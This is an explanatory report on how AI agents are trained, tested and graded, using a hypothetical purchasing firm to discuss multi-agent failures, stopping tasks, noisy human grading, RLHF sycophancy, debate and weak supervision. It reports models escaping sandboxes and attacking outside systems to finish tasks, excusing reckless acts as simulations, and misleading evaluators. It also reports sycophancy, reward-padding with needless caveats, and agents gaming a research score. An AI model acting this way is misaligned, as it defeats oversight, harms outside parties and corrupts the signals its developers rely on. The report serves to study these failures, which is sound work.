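Suppose the firm divides a purchase between two agents. The first receives the instructions, researches the market and sends the second a list of suitable suppliers with prices. It leaves out the restriction because the second agent asked only for prices. The second agent sees a good offer from the barred supplier and asks for a quote. A reviewer who read either transcript alone would probably find good work, since only the first agent saw the restriction and only the second contacted the supplier. The reviewer might select that transcript as an example for supervised fine-tuning.

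Anthropic researchers found that AI organizations, in which several agents share a job, were more effective but less aligned than single agents. A firm that audits its agents one at a time could therefore overestimate how well they behave together. It would also need to store their transcripts so that a reviewer could follow a request from one agent to the next. Even with the complete record, the best method in the Who&When tests identified the agent responsible for a failure only about half the time.

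The agents can belong to different firms. In one case that OpenAI describes, researchers told a model to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. One was Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. It used the discovery and credited OpenAI's submission. A reviewer reading the Claude transcript would have no reason to suspect that the idea had come from a sandbox escape.

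The four Anthropic incidents don't help with this kind of failure, because one instance of Claude worked alone in each run. Anthropic is adapting its tests to include settings with several agents, runs of thousands of turns, and tasks that are impossible as specified.

Training against failures between agents is harder than testing for them. In reinforcement learning, all the agents have to run together and share a score, so the algorithm has to work out which agent caused a failure as well as which step. If the firm trains only the second agent, that agent may learn to distrust every list it receives. Training the first agent to pass on every instruction would be more sensible, but the firm can only choose that fix after someone has compared the two transcripts.

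### Building tests from incidents

OpenAI designed a model to work on its own for very long periods and at first limited its use to monitored work inside the company. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox. The new model often kept trying, which produced failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. Tests for those failures would have been of little use with the earlier models, because a model that stops after a few minutes doesn't show how it would behave in the second hour.

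OpenAI paused access and built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that improving the model on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long episodes, and that training the model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. It then added a monitor that follows the whole episode instead of single actions and can pause the work and alert the user.

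OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. After several weeks of restored access, it had seen no serious circumvention. But OpenAI's account gives no failure rates, and the company introduced the training and the monitor together, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed or whether the training alone made the model misbehave less.

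Training a model to remember instructions avoids much of the shortage of examples in failure B, because it needs no examples of the actual failure. The firm could add harmless instructions to ordinary long tasks, such as quoting all prices in euros or leaving one warehouse out of every comparison, and use a rule to check at the end whether the model followed them. Forgetting to leave out a warehouse is probably as common as forgetting that a supplier is barred, but it does no harm, so the firm can collect these lapses from real work. Each episode would still take days, but the firm would be running it anyway.

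### Rewarding an agent for stopping

An agent that remembers its instructions may still break them when they prevent it from finishing a task. Impossible tasks played a large part in the Anthropic incidents. The internal research model looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended, and broke into an outside system in the meantime.

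Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not anticipate this. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its limits. Anthropic's new tests include one, and such exercises can also be used for training.

A developer takes an existing RL environment that teaches an ability, such as writing a program or placing an order, and adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, for example by removing a permission the task requires. The developer then changes the score so that the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Such a task can be much shorter than the incident that inspired it. The harmful behavior should also be common, because the task leaves no honest way to succeed. A rule can often check whether the model tried to get around the obstacle.

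For the purchasing firm, the task might be to buy 40 chairs by Friday when only the barred supplier has them in stock. An agent that asks that supplier for a quote scores 0, and one that tells the manager the order can't be filled scores 1. This teaches the agent what to do when it remembers the restriction. The firm would still need to train the agent to remember instructions, because a summary may have dropped the restriction. The same method suits split orders well. The task can have urgent goods and an absent manager, with a reward only if the agent waits for the manager.

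Agents may also need a clear way to stop. In one set of replays, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task with a command if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, and that it would lose nothing by doing so. The model ended the task within four turns every time when replayed from the point where it found that its target was gone. It ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet it was using was real.

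### Leaving the stopping tasks out of Mythos 5

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few environments like these but doubted their quality. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazier and little evidence that they would help. It therefore trained two versions of the model, leaving these environments out of the second and adjusting its rewards to penalize unnecessary clarifying questions.

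The second version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and it did about as well as an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5.

After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the environments had been a mistake. It no longer thinks they did much to make the model lazy, and says that omitting them probably contributed to its unusual misalignment. To test this, its researchers went back to a checkpoint saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training the model with a wider set of alignment environments. They then measured biased reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion, such as that publishing a package "isn't really" an attack. Another model scored the answers in 12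 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Continued as the released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Ordinary training lowered the mean by 1.1 points, and training with more of these environments lowered it by 2.4. This is good evidence that the environments help, but it doesn't show how the rejected first version would have scored, because that version had only a few early environments. Anthropic also built the scenarios to draw out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which may tilt the comparison a little against Mythos 5. As for usability, the two original versions differed in two ways, so employees may have preferred the second mainly because it asked fewer needless questions.

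The decision to leave out the environments went wrong partly because Anthropic lacked the right test. Its standard alignment tests had placed the released model close to Mythos Preview. On the later test of biased reasoning, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, far better than Mythos 5's 4.1. Nobody had been tracking biased reasoning closely across training runs, so the harm was hard to see, while employees noticed the gain in usability directly.

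Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were trained after Anthropic had expanded its set of alignment environments. In a simulated version of the incidents, they took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training explains the newer models' behavior or whether those models have become better at recognizing tests.

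Most of the evidence about training comes from Anthropic, which has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, but it has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of an August report, using only the report itself. A METR report of November 5 covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. That report is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

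### When the training tasks are faulty

Some impossible tasks get into training by accident. If the developer doesn't know that a task is impossible, its score rewards whatever looks like success, which may be fabricated data or a way around a login. Anthropic found traces of this in the training of Mythos 5. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in certain computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The behavior became less common as training went on, so the environments do not seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the model's biased reasoning.

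Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to production only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through after human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives.

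To see what effect many of these flaws could have together, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to complete its tasks. One simulation was based on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The route to the goal went through Hugging Face's systems, and the model could find other agents' notes on how to attack them. The model trained on the flawed environments carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so.

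The purchasing firm could make the reverse mistake when it builds its stopping tasks. Suppose it writes 200 tasks in which only the barred supplier is supposed to be available, but in 20 of them the simulated catalog lists a second supplier that the firm overlooked. An agent that orders from this second supplier has acted correctly but scores 0. Training on those 20 tasks would teach the agent to give up while a legitimate option remained, which is the laziness that Anthropic had feared. The firm can catch much of this by reading the transcripts of agents that scored 0 and by adding solvable versions of the same tasks, where stopping scores 0.

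## What happens when graders cannot tell good work from bad?

A simple rule can score the purchasing firm's stopping tasks, because an agent either contacted the barred supplier or didn't. No such rule exists for Failure C, in which the agents' memos on supplier risk favor suppliers the firm already uses, so a person has to judge whether a memo is fair. Reviewers will sometimes judge wrongly, and the harm depends mainly on whether their errors are random or systematic. The firm can offset random errors by collecting more labels, but if reviewers tend to prefer the slanted memo, more labels will strengthen the agents' slant.

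### Random errors

Suppose the firm shows its reviewers pairs of memos on the same supplier, one fair and one slanted. It records +1 when a reviewer prefers the fair memo and −1 when the reviewer prefers the slanted one, and *m* is the average of these labels. If attentive reviewers choose the fair memo 75% of the time, *m* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Now let a share *e* of the labels flip at random, because reviewers get tired or click the wrong button. A flipped label counts with the opposite sign, so the average shrinks to

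(1 − *e*)*m* − *em* = (1 − 2*e*)*m*

By chance, the average of *n* labels typically strays from its expected value by up to 1/√*n*. If the firm wants the average to be at least twice that large, it needs

*n* ≥ 4 ÷ (*m*²(1 − 2*e*)²)

If no labels are flipped, 16 are enough to show which memo the reviewers prefer. If 40% are flipped at random, the firm needs 400. Flipping a fraction *e* of labels at random multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 25 when *e* is 40%. At 50%, no number of labels is enough.

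| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with clean ones | Clean labels that 50 such labels are worth | How often two such graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 32 | 82% |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 18 | 68% |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 8 | 58% |
| 40% | 25 times | 2 | 52% |

The last column is (1 − *e*)² + *e*², the chance that both graders are right or both are wrong. It assumes that their errors are independent and that one memo in each pair is clearly better.

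Theory and experiment broadly support this. A mathematical bound in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) implies the same factor for training on preference pairs, apart from a logarithmic term. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a large reward model as a substitute for people's true preferences to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and measured how much a language model could improve by optimizing against those smaller models. The attainable improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same trend held when about a third of the labels were wrong at random, but reaching the same improvement took more comparisons.

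At that rate, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%. A developer with a million comparisons can therefore tolerate a lot of random error, but a firm with only fifty cannot, because with 40% of the labels flipped, fifty comparisons are worth only two correctly labelled ones. The experiments also leave out systematic error, which is worse than random error. They treated the large reward model's judgments as correct and added only random mistakes.

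### How often graders agree

A developer can estimate random grading error by having two people grade the same work, but published figures are scarce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most of the major papers on RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students judged whether programs were correct, and their judgments correlated at 0.63.

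Experts don't do much better on complex work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. If independent random errors caused all the disagreement, each expert would be wrong about 18% of the time, and training would need about 2.4 times as many labels as with error-free labels, which would be expensive at an hour each but manageable.

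Agreement figures for AI agents can look better. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people used written rubrics to choose the better of two agent runs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But language models had already compared the pairs, and the dataset kept only those where a second check confirmed the first verdict, which probably removed many of the contested pairs.

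Average agreement rates also hide the hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, but 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. A reviewer's ordinary workload is mostly the first kind of text, but a subtly slanted memo is probably the second.

When failures are rare, graders may agree on most items even if they cannot tell good work from bad. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of items, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067. Nearly all the items were correct, so high agreement was likely even by chance. Two graders who each marked a random 4% of items as wrong would also agree about 92% of the time.

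Graders can disagree even when they are careful. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages using a shared, calibrated rubric. Intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters score the same items, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and some scored consistently lower than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested that one put safety first, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Training a model on their average scores would push it toward a compromise that none of them would support.

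Larger panels make scores more repeatable. For simulated counseling sessions, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 for single experts and 0.79 to 0.84 for panel averages on four of five measures. The panel average reached only 0.30 on the fifth measure, a skill that counselors had little chance to show because the simulated clients were compliant.

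The firm also can't learn from the agreement rate whether its reviewers tend to prefer the fair memo or the slanted one. Two reviewers who each independently prefer the same memo 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs, whichever memo it is.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose the firm's reviewers prefer the slanted memo 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident about a supplier they know. The majority of 11 labels would then favor that memo about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels about 98% of the time. Extra labels measure the reviewers' preference more reliably, but in this case they prefer the flawed memo.

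Training can then turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which many developers use to fit reward models, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other:

score of slanted memo − score of fair memo = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

In the idealized form of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each answer by *e* (here the mathematical constant, about 2.72) raised to β times its score. The number β describes how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the memos differ only in their slant, this gives

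odds of a slanted memo after training = odds before training × 1.5^β

If agents slant 30% of their memos before training, the share rises to 39% at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10, even though no reviewer prefers slanted memos by more than 60 to 40.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this mechanism for models that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimization makes a behavior more common if it is overrepresented among high-reward answers, and they trace such rewards to a bias in the people who label the pairs. In their experiments, reward models scored agreement above correction on 30% to 40% of prompts. They favored correction on the rest, so a model can become more sycophantic on some questions while its average score looks fine.

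### Learning to convince the evaluator

Graders' mistakes can also grow during training, if the model learns which wrong answers they accept. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks: answering two-choice questions about a long passage, and writing short programs. They fine-tuned small models of about 7 billion weights, then trained them further by RLHF. For the questions, one reward model was trained on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and another on human judgments of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because student evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

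People then judged answers from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned a bonus for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after RLHF |
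|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while correctness barely improved. The trained models invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, so new labels from them would push training in the wrong direction. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

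Later work has cast doubt on how much of this would happen in a normal training run. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment. They report that the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the passage. They fixed both problems, switched to a newer model and trained it on the general reward. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed close to chance.

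Their evidence is also partial, because they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Nobody knows whether evaluators would still have made more mistakes with the corrected setup. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information apparently kept the model from learning to answer correctly but did not always make it learn to mislead.

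The original authors replied to a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many training frameworks shorten long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates a real reviewer who has no time to check long references. Chandna and colleagues answer that developers would normally treat such missing text as a bug. Either way, the experiment concerns a grader that lacks the facts needed to judge an answer. The purchasing firm's reviewers are in much the same position, because they see one memo and never the matching memo about a newcomer. The experiment gives the firm reason to worry, but its effect sizes are a poor guide to what the firm should expect.

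### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already misled people in a real product. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

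The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off but did not name sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch tests measured. The company released the update because of the users' response and finished the rollout on April 25. By April 27, it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the earlier version the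 next day.

OpenAI used users' approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether it was ready, so both steps had the same bias. The company had 500 million weekly users and plenty of ratings, but a larger A/B test would probably have made the wrong decision look better supported. The better evidence came from a few testers, whose vague complaint was easy to overrule because nobody could quantify it.

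Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional early-access phase for some updates, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users tire of, but it would do less about flaws they never notice.

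### Rewarding caveats and dismissing warnings

A reward for a desirable quality can still train unwanted behavior. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post on its alignment and security work, this happened with a reward for honesty during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept earning the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, and changed the environments.

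Honest answers often include caveats, so a grader that rewards caveats will be right much of the time. Once the model optimizes for that reward, it adds caveats whether or not anything is uncertain. Anthropic could catch this because the extra disclaimers were easy to see in the text, whereas a slanted memo has no sign that obvious.

People also made mistakes when checking rewards. For example, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on flawed RL environments. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

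Wrongly dismissing a flag can do far more harm than wrongly upholding one, because a faulty environment may then go on rewarding cheating in every episode that uses it. Wrongly upholding a flag only wastes the time someone spends examining a sound environment. Reviewers checking the purchasing firm's detector would be tempted to dismiss real flags, because with 1,000 false flags for every 4.5 real split orders, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.5% of the time.

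### What a written rubric can fix

A rubric, a written list of grading criteria, can remove most of the random error. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, splits each task into factual checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance or a required field is present. Human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time. By essentially the same measure, Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed 71% of the time when they judged overall quality. The tasks differ, but asking raters about specific facts instead of overall quality probably explains much of the gap.

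Someone still has to choose a rubric's criteria, and experts can choose differently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' rubrics typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Graders who each apply their own rubric consistently can therefore still reward different things. If they share one rubric, they will all miss whatever it omits.

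Suppose the firm scores supplier memos on whether they cite the latest accounts, report late deliveries, name a backup supplier and fit on two pages. Reviewers could agree almost perfectly on the scores. But a slanted memo and a fair one could both earn full marks, because they could cite the same facts and differ only in how they weigh them. Reinforcement learning on these scores would do nothing to discourage slant, since memos that differed only in slant would score the same.

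The rubric could also make matters worse. For example, the firm might add a sensible-sounding rule that a supplier needs three years of delivery records with the firm to be rated low-risk. Existing suppliers can meet this rule, but no newcomer can, however good its record elsewhere. Reviewers who had only occasionally favored existing suppliers would then mark down every memo that fairly rated a newcomer low-risk, and they would agree with one another.

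A useful criterion would require suppliers with equivalent records to receive equivalent ratings. Reviewers can check that only by comparing memos, and the firm would think to add this criterion only if somebody already suspected that the ratings were slanted.

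## Can weak, partial or machine-made judgments replace reliable human grades?

Even if someone at the purchasing firm suspects that the supplier memos favor existing suppliers, the firm still can't collect good labels, because its reviewers prefer the slanted memo 60% of the time. Researchers have tried several ways to deal with unreliable graders. They give the judge help, train on the poor labels anyway, ask experts only for the part of a judgment they can make, or have models do the grading while people check a sample. One method deliberately trains on flawed answers. All of these methods still need some trustworthy judgment, but some need much more than others.

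### Critics and debate

People who can't find a flaw themselves may recognize it once someone points it out. A critic model looks for flaws in an answer and reports them to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, although the critics also invented some problems. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. If each side exposes the other's errors, the verdict could serve as a training label for answers that the judge couldn't have graded alone.

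Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how much debate helps people judge claims. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on little-known subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single adviser argued for one statement, whether true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

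After the debate, judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance but a large improvement for training. If a correct choice counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label rose from −0.17 to +0.15. Labels averaging −0.17 point to the false statement, whereas about 170 labels averaging +0.15 are enough to show which statement is true, by the formula for random errors. This assumes that judges err equally often on every pair, but on some pairs most of them may still have chosen the false statement after the debate.

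Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question instead of the one debated. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as the benefit carrying over, but their own test could not distinguish this gain from chance (p = 1.0). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives the main result some support. In that earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

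Model judges gave mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When similar model judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself.

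Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers software can check. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge labeled the answer correct or incorrect. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

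In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer far less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test both conditions before training.

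Most of the improvement came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the rate at which judges approved wrong answers. This matters because training reinforces every wrong answer a judge approves. The rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit with less work.

These experiments labeled answers but did not train on the labels. Carro and colleagues describe two studies that did train models through debate. In one, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with an ordinary model grader. In the other, Wells and colleagues improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

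The firm's reviewers are hard to help because most of what they read in a memo is correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to assist people who can see the output of an AI system they know is usually, but not always, right. A critic that sees only one memo would also be little help, since all the facts in it are true.

The firm could instead give the critic a second memo, about a newcomer with an equivalent record. The critic might then point out that both suppliers delivered late twice last year, but only the newcomer's memo calls this a warning sign. A reviewer can check that in a minute. The firm should also tell the critic to argue against the original memo. A critic that is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' work, may find the slanted memo fair if it is built on the same model as the agents.

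### Learning from a weak teacher

A strong model trained on poor labels can sometimes outperform the labeler. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and Elasky and colleagues cite the result as evidence that weak supervision can bring out strong abilities. This may be because the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to show which task to apply it to.

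Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student score of 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI agents to improve this number. The teacher was a Qwen model with about 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a newer one with about 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the copies, and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings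 and a server that scored its ideas. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

The agents developed their methods on chat tasks. When Anthropic tried the best method on other kinds of task, it recovered nearly all of the gap in math (a PGR of 0.94) but only about half in coding (0.47), though even that was twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in math but made coding worse. Anthropic then used the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It suspects this is because it tried only one idea, with a simple way of scoring. It also says that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with, so their methods may fail elsewhere.

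Some agents also tried to game the score. On math problems, the most common answer was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a task about judging whether programs were correct, another found that it could run the programs against tests and read off the answers. Anthropic caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. Neither trick would help with a task that lacks known answers, which is where a principal would need weak labels.

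PGR has the same limitation, because calculating it requires correct labels for the ceiling and the test. The firm has none for its supplier memos. It would have to borrow a method that worked on other tasks and trust it to work on memos, which the coding and production results suggest is risky. Anthropic hopes this will change, arguing that methods that worked across many kinds of tasks could train models to evaluate work that is hard to verify. Its technical report on the same study says that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations.

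Even a good general method might not remove the reviewers' slant. A student can overcome a teacher's mistakes more easily when those mistakes follow no pattern. The firm's reviewers mistakenly trust familiar suppliers more, which is a very simple pattern, and a strong model could learn it as easily as it learns to assess risk. Training on the reviewers' unaided labels is therefore the least promising route for failure C.

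### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no single person knows enough to give the right answer, but several people can each recognize some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

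The method works for multiple-choice questions with *K* options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the principal picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in their field. A yes gives the principal the full answer, while a no gives a partial label that rules out one option.

A model that answers correctly never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that answers incorrectly avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), because only one of the *K* − 1 wrong options has been ruled out. If *A* is the model's accuracy and *q* is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then

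*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), so *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose the purchasing firm wants to know how often its agents correctly identify a supplier's main risk, which may be finances, deliveries, legal troubles or data security. It collects 300 partial labels, and the agents avoid the ruled-out option in 270 cases, so *q* is 0.9. The estimated accuracy is then 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Treating *q* itself as the accuracy would give 90%.

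Partial labels contain less information, so the firm needs more of them. The estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2.6 for 300 full labels. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of *n* full labels takes *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) partial ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the model's accuracy. In this example, matching 100 full labels takes about 386 partial ones. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, matching a single full label would take 71. The method therefore works best when there are few options and the model is already fairly accurate.

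Yin and colleagues generated their partial labels from benchmarks with known answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so the labels had no errors. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, combining full and partial labels gave an estimated accuracy of 91.9%, close to the 92.7% from all the full labels. They also used the estimate as the score in automated searches for better agent systems, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones. The searches changed how the systems organized their calls to a model, not the model's weights, so this is only indirect evidence that partial labels would work for corrective training.

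The method could show whether the agents identify the main risk less accurately for existing suppliers than for newcomers. It would be harder to use on the overall risk rating, where the slant matters most, because each of the four kinds of risk has its own specialist but no specialist covers a rating of "low", "medium" or "high". An accountant can say that the accounts are sound, and a logistics manager can say that deliveries are slow, but the slant lies in how much weight the memo gives to each finding.

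### Machine grades with human checks

Another approach lets models do most of the grading and has people check a sample. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *ProofVerifier* to train models that judge mathematical proofs. They needed thousands of correct and incorrect proofs with reliable labels. They had AI models write most of the proofs, then labeled the proofs in three steps.

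1. **Grade.** Three models judged each proof five times in total. The team kept only proofs on which all five judgments agreed.
2. **Check a sample from each slice.** A slice is all the proofs that come from the same source of problems, writing instructions and generating model. People checked a small sample of each slice in three rounds, covering up to about 2.5% of it and at least 30 proofs. To pass, the models' labels had to agree with theirs at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively.
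3. **Accept or discard the whole slice.** If a slice failed a round, the team threw it away. If it passed, they generated the rest of the slice and kept the models' labels.

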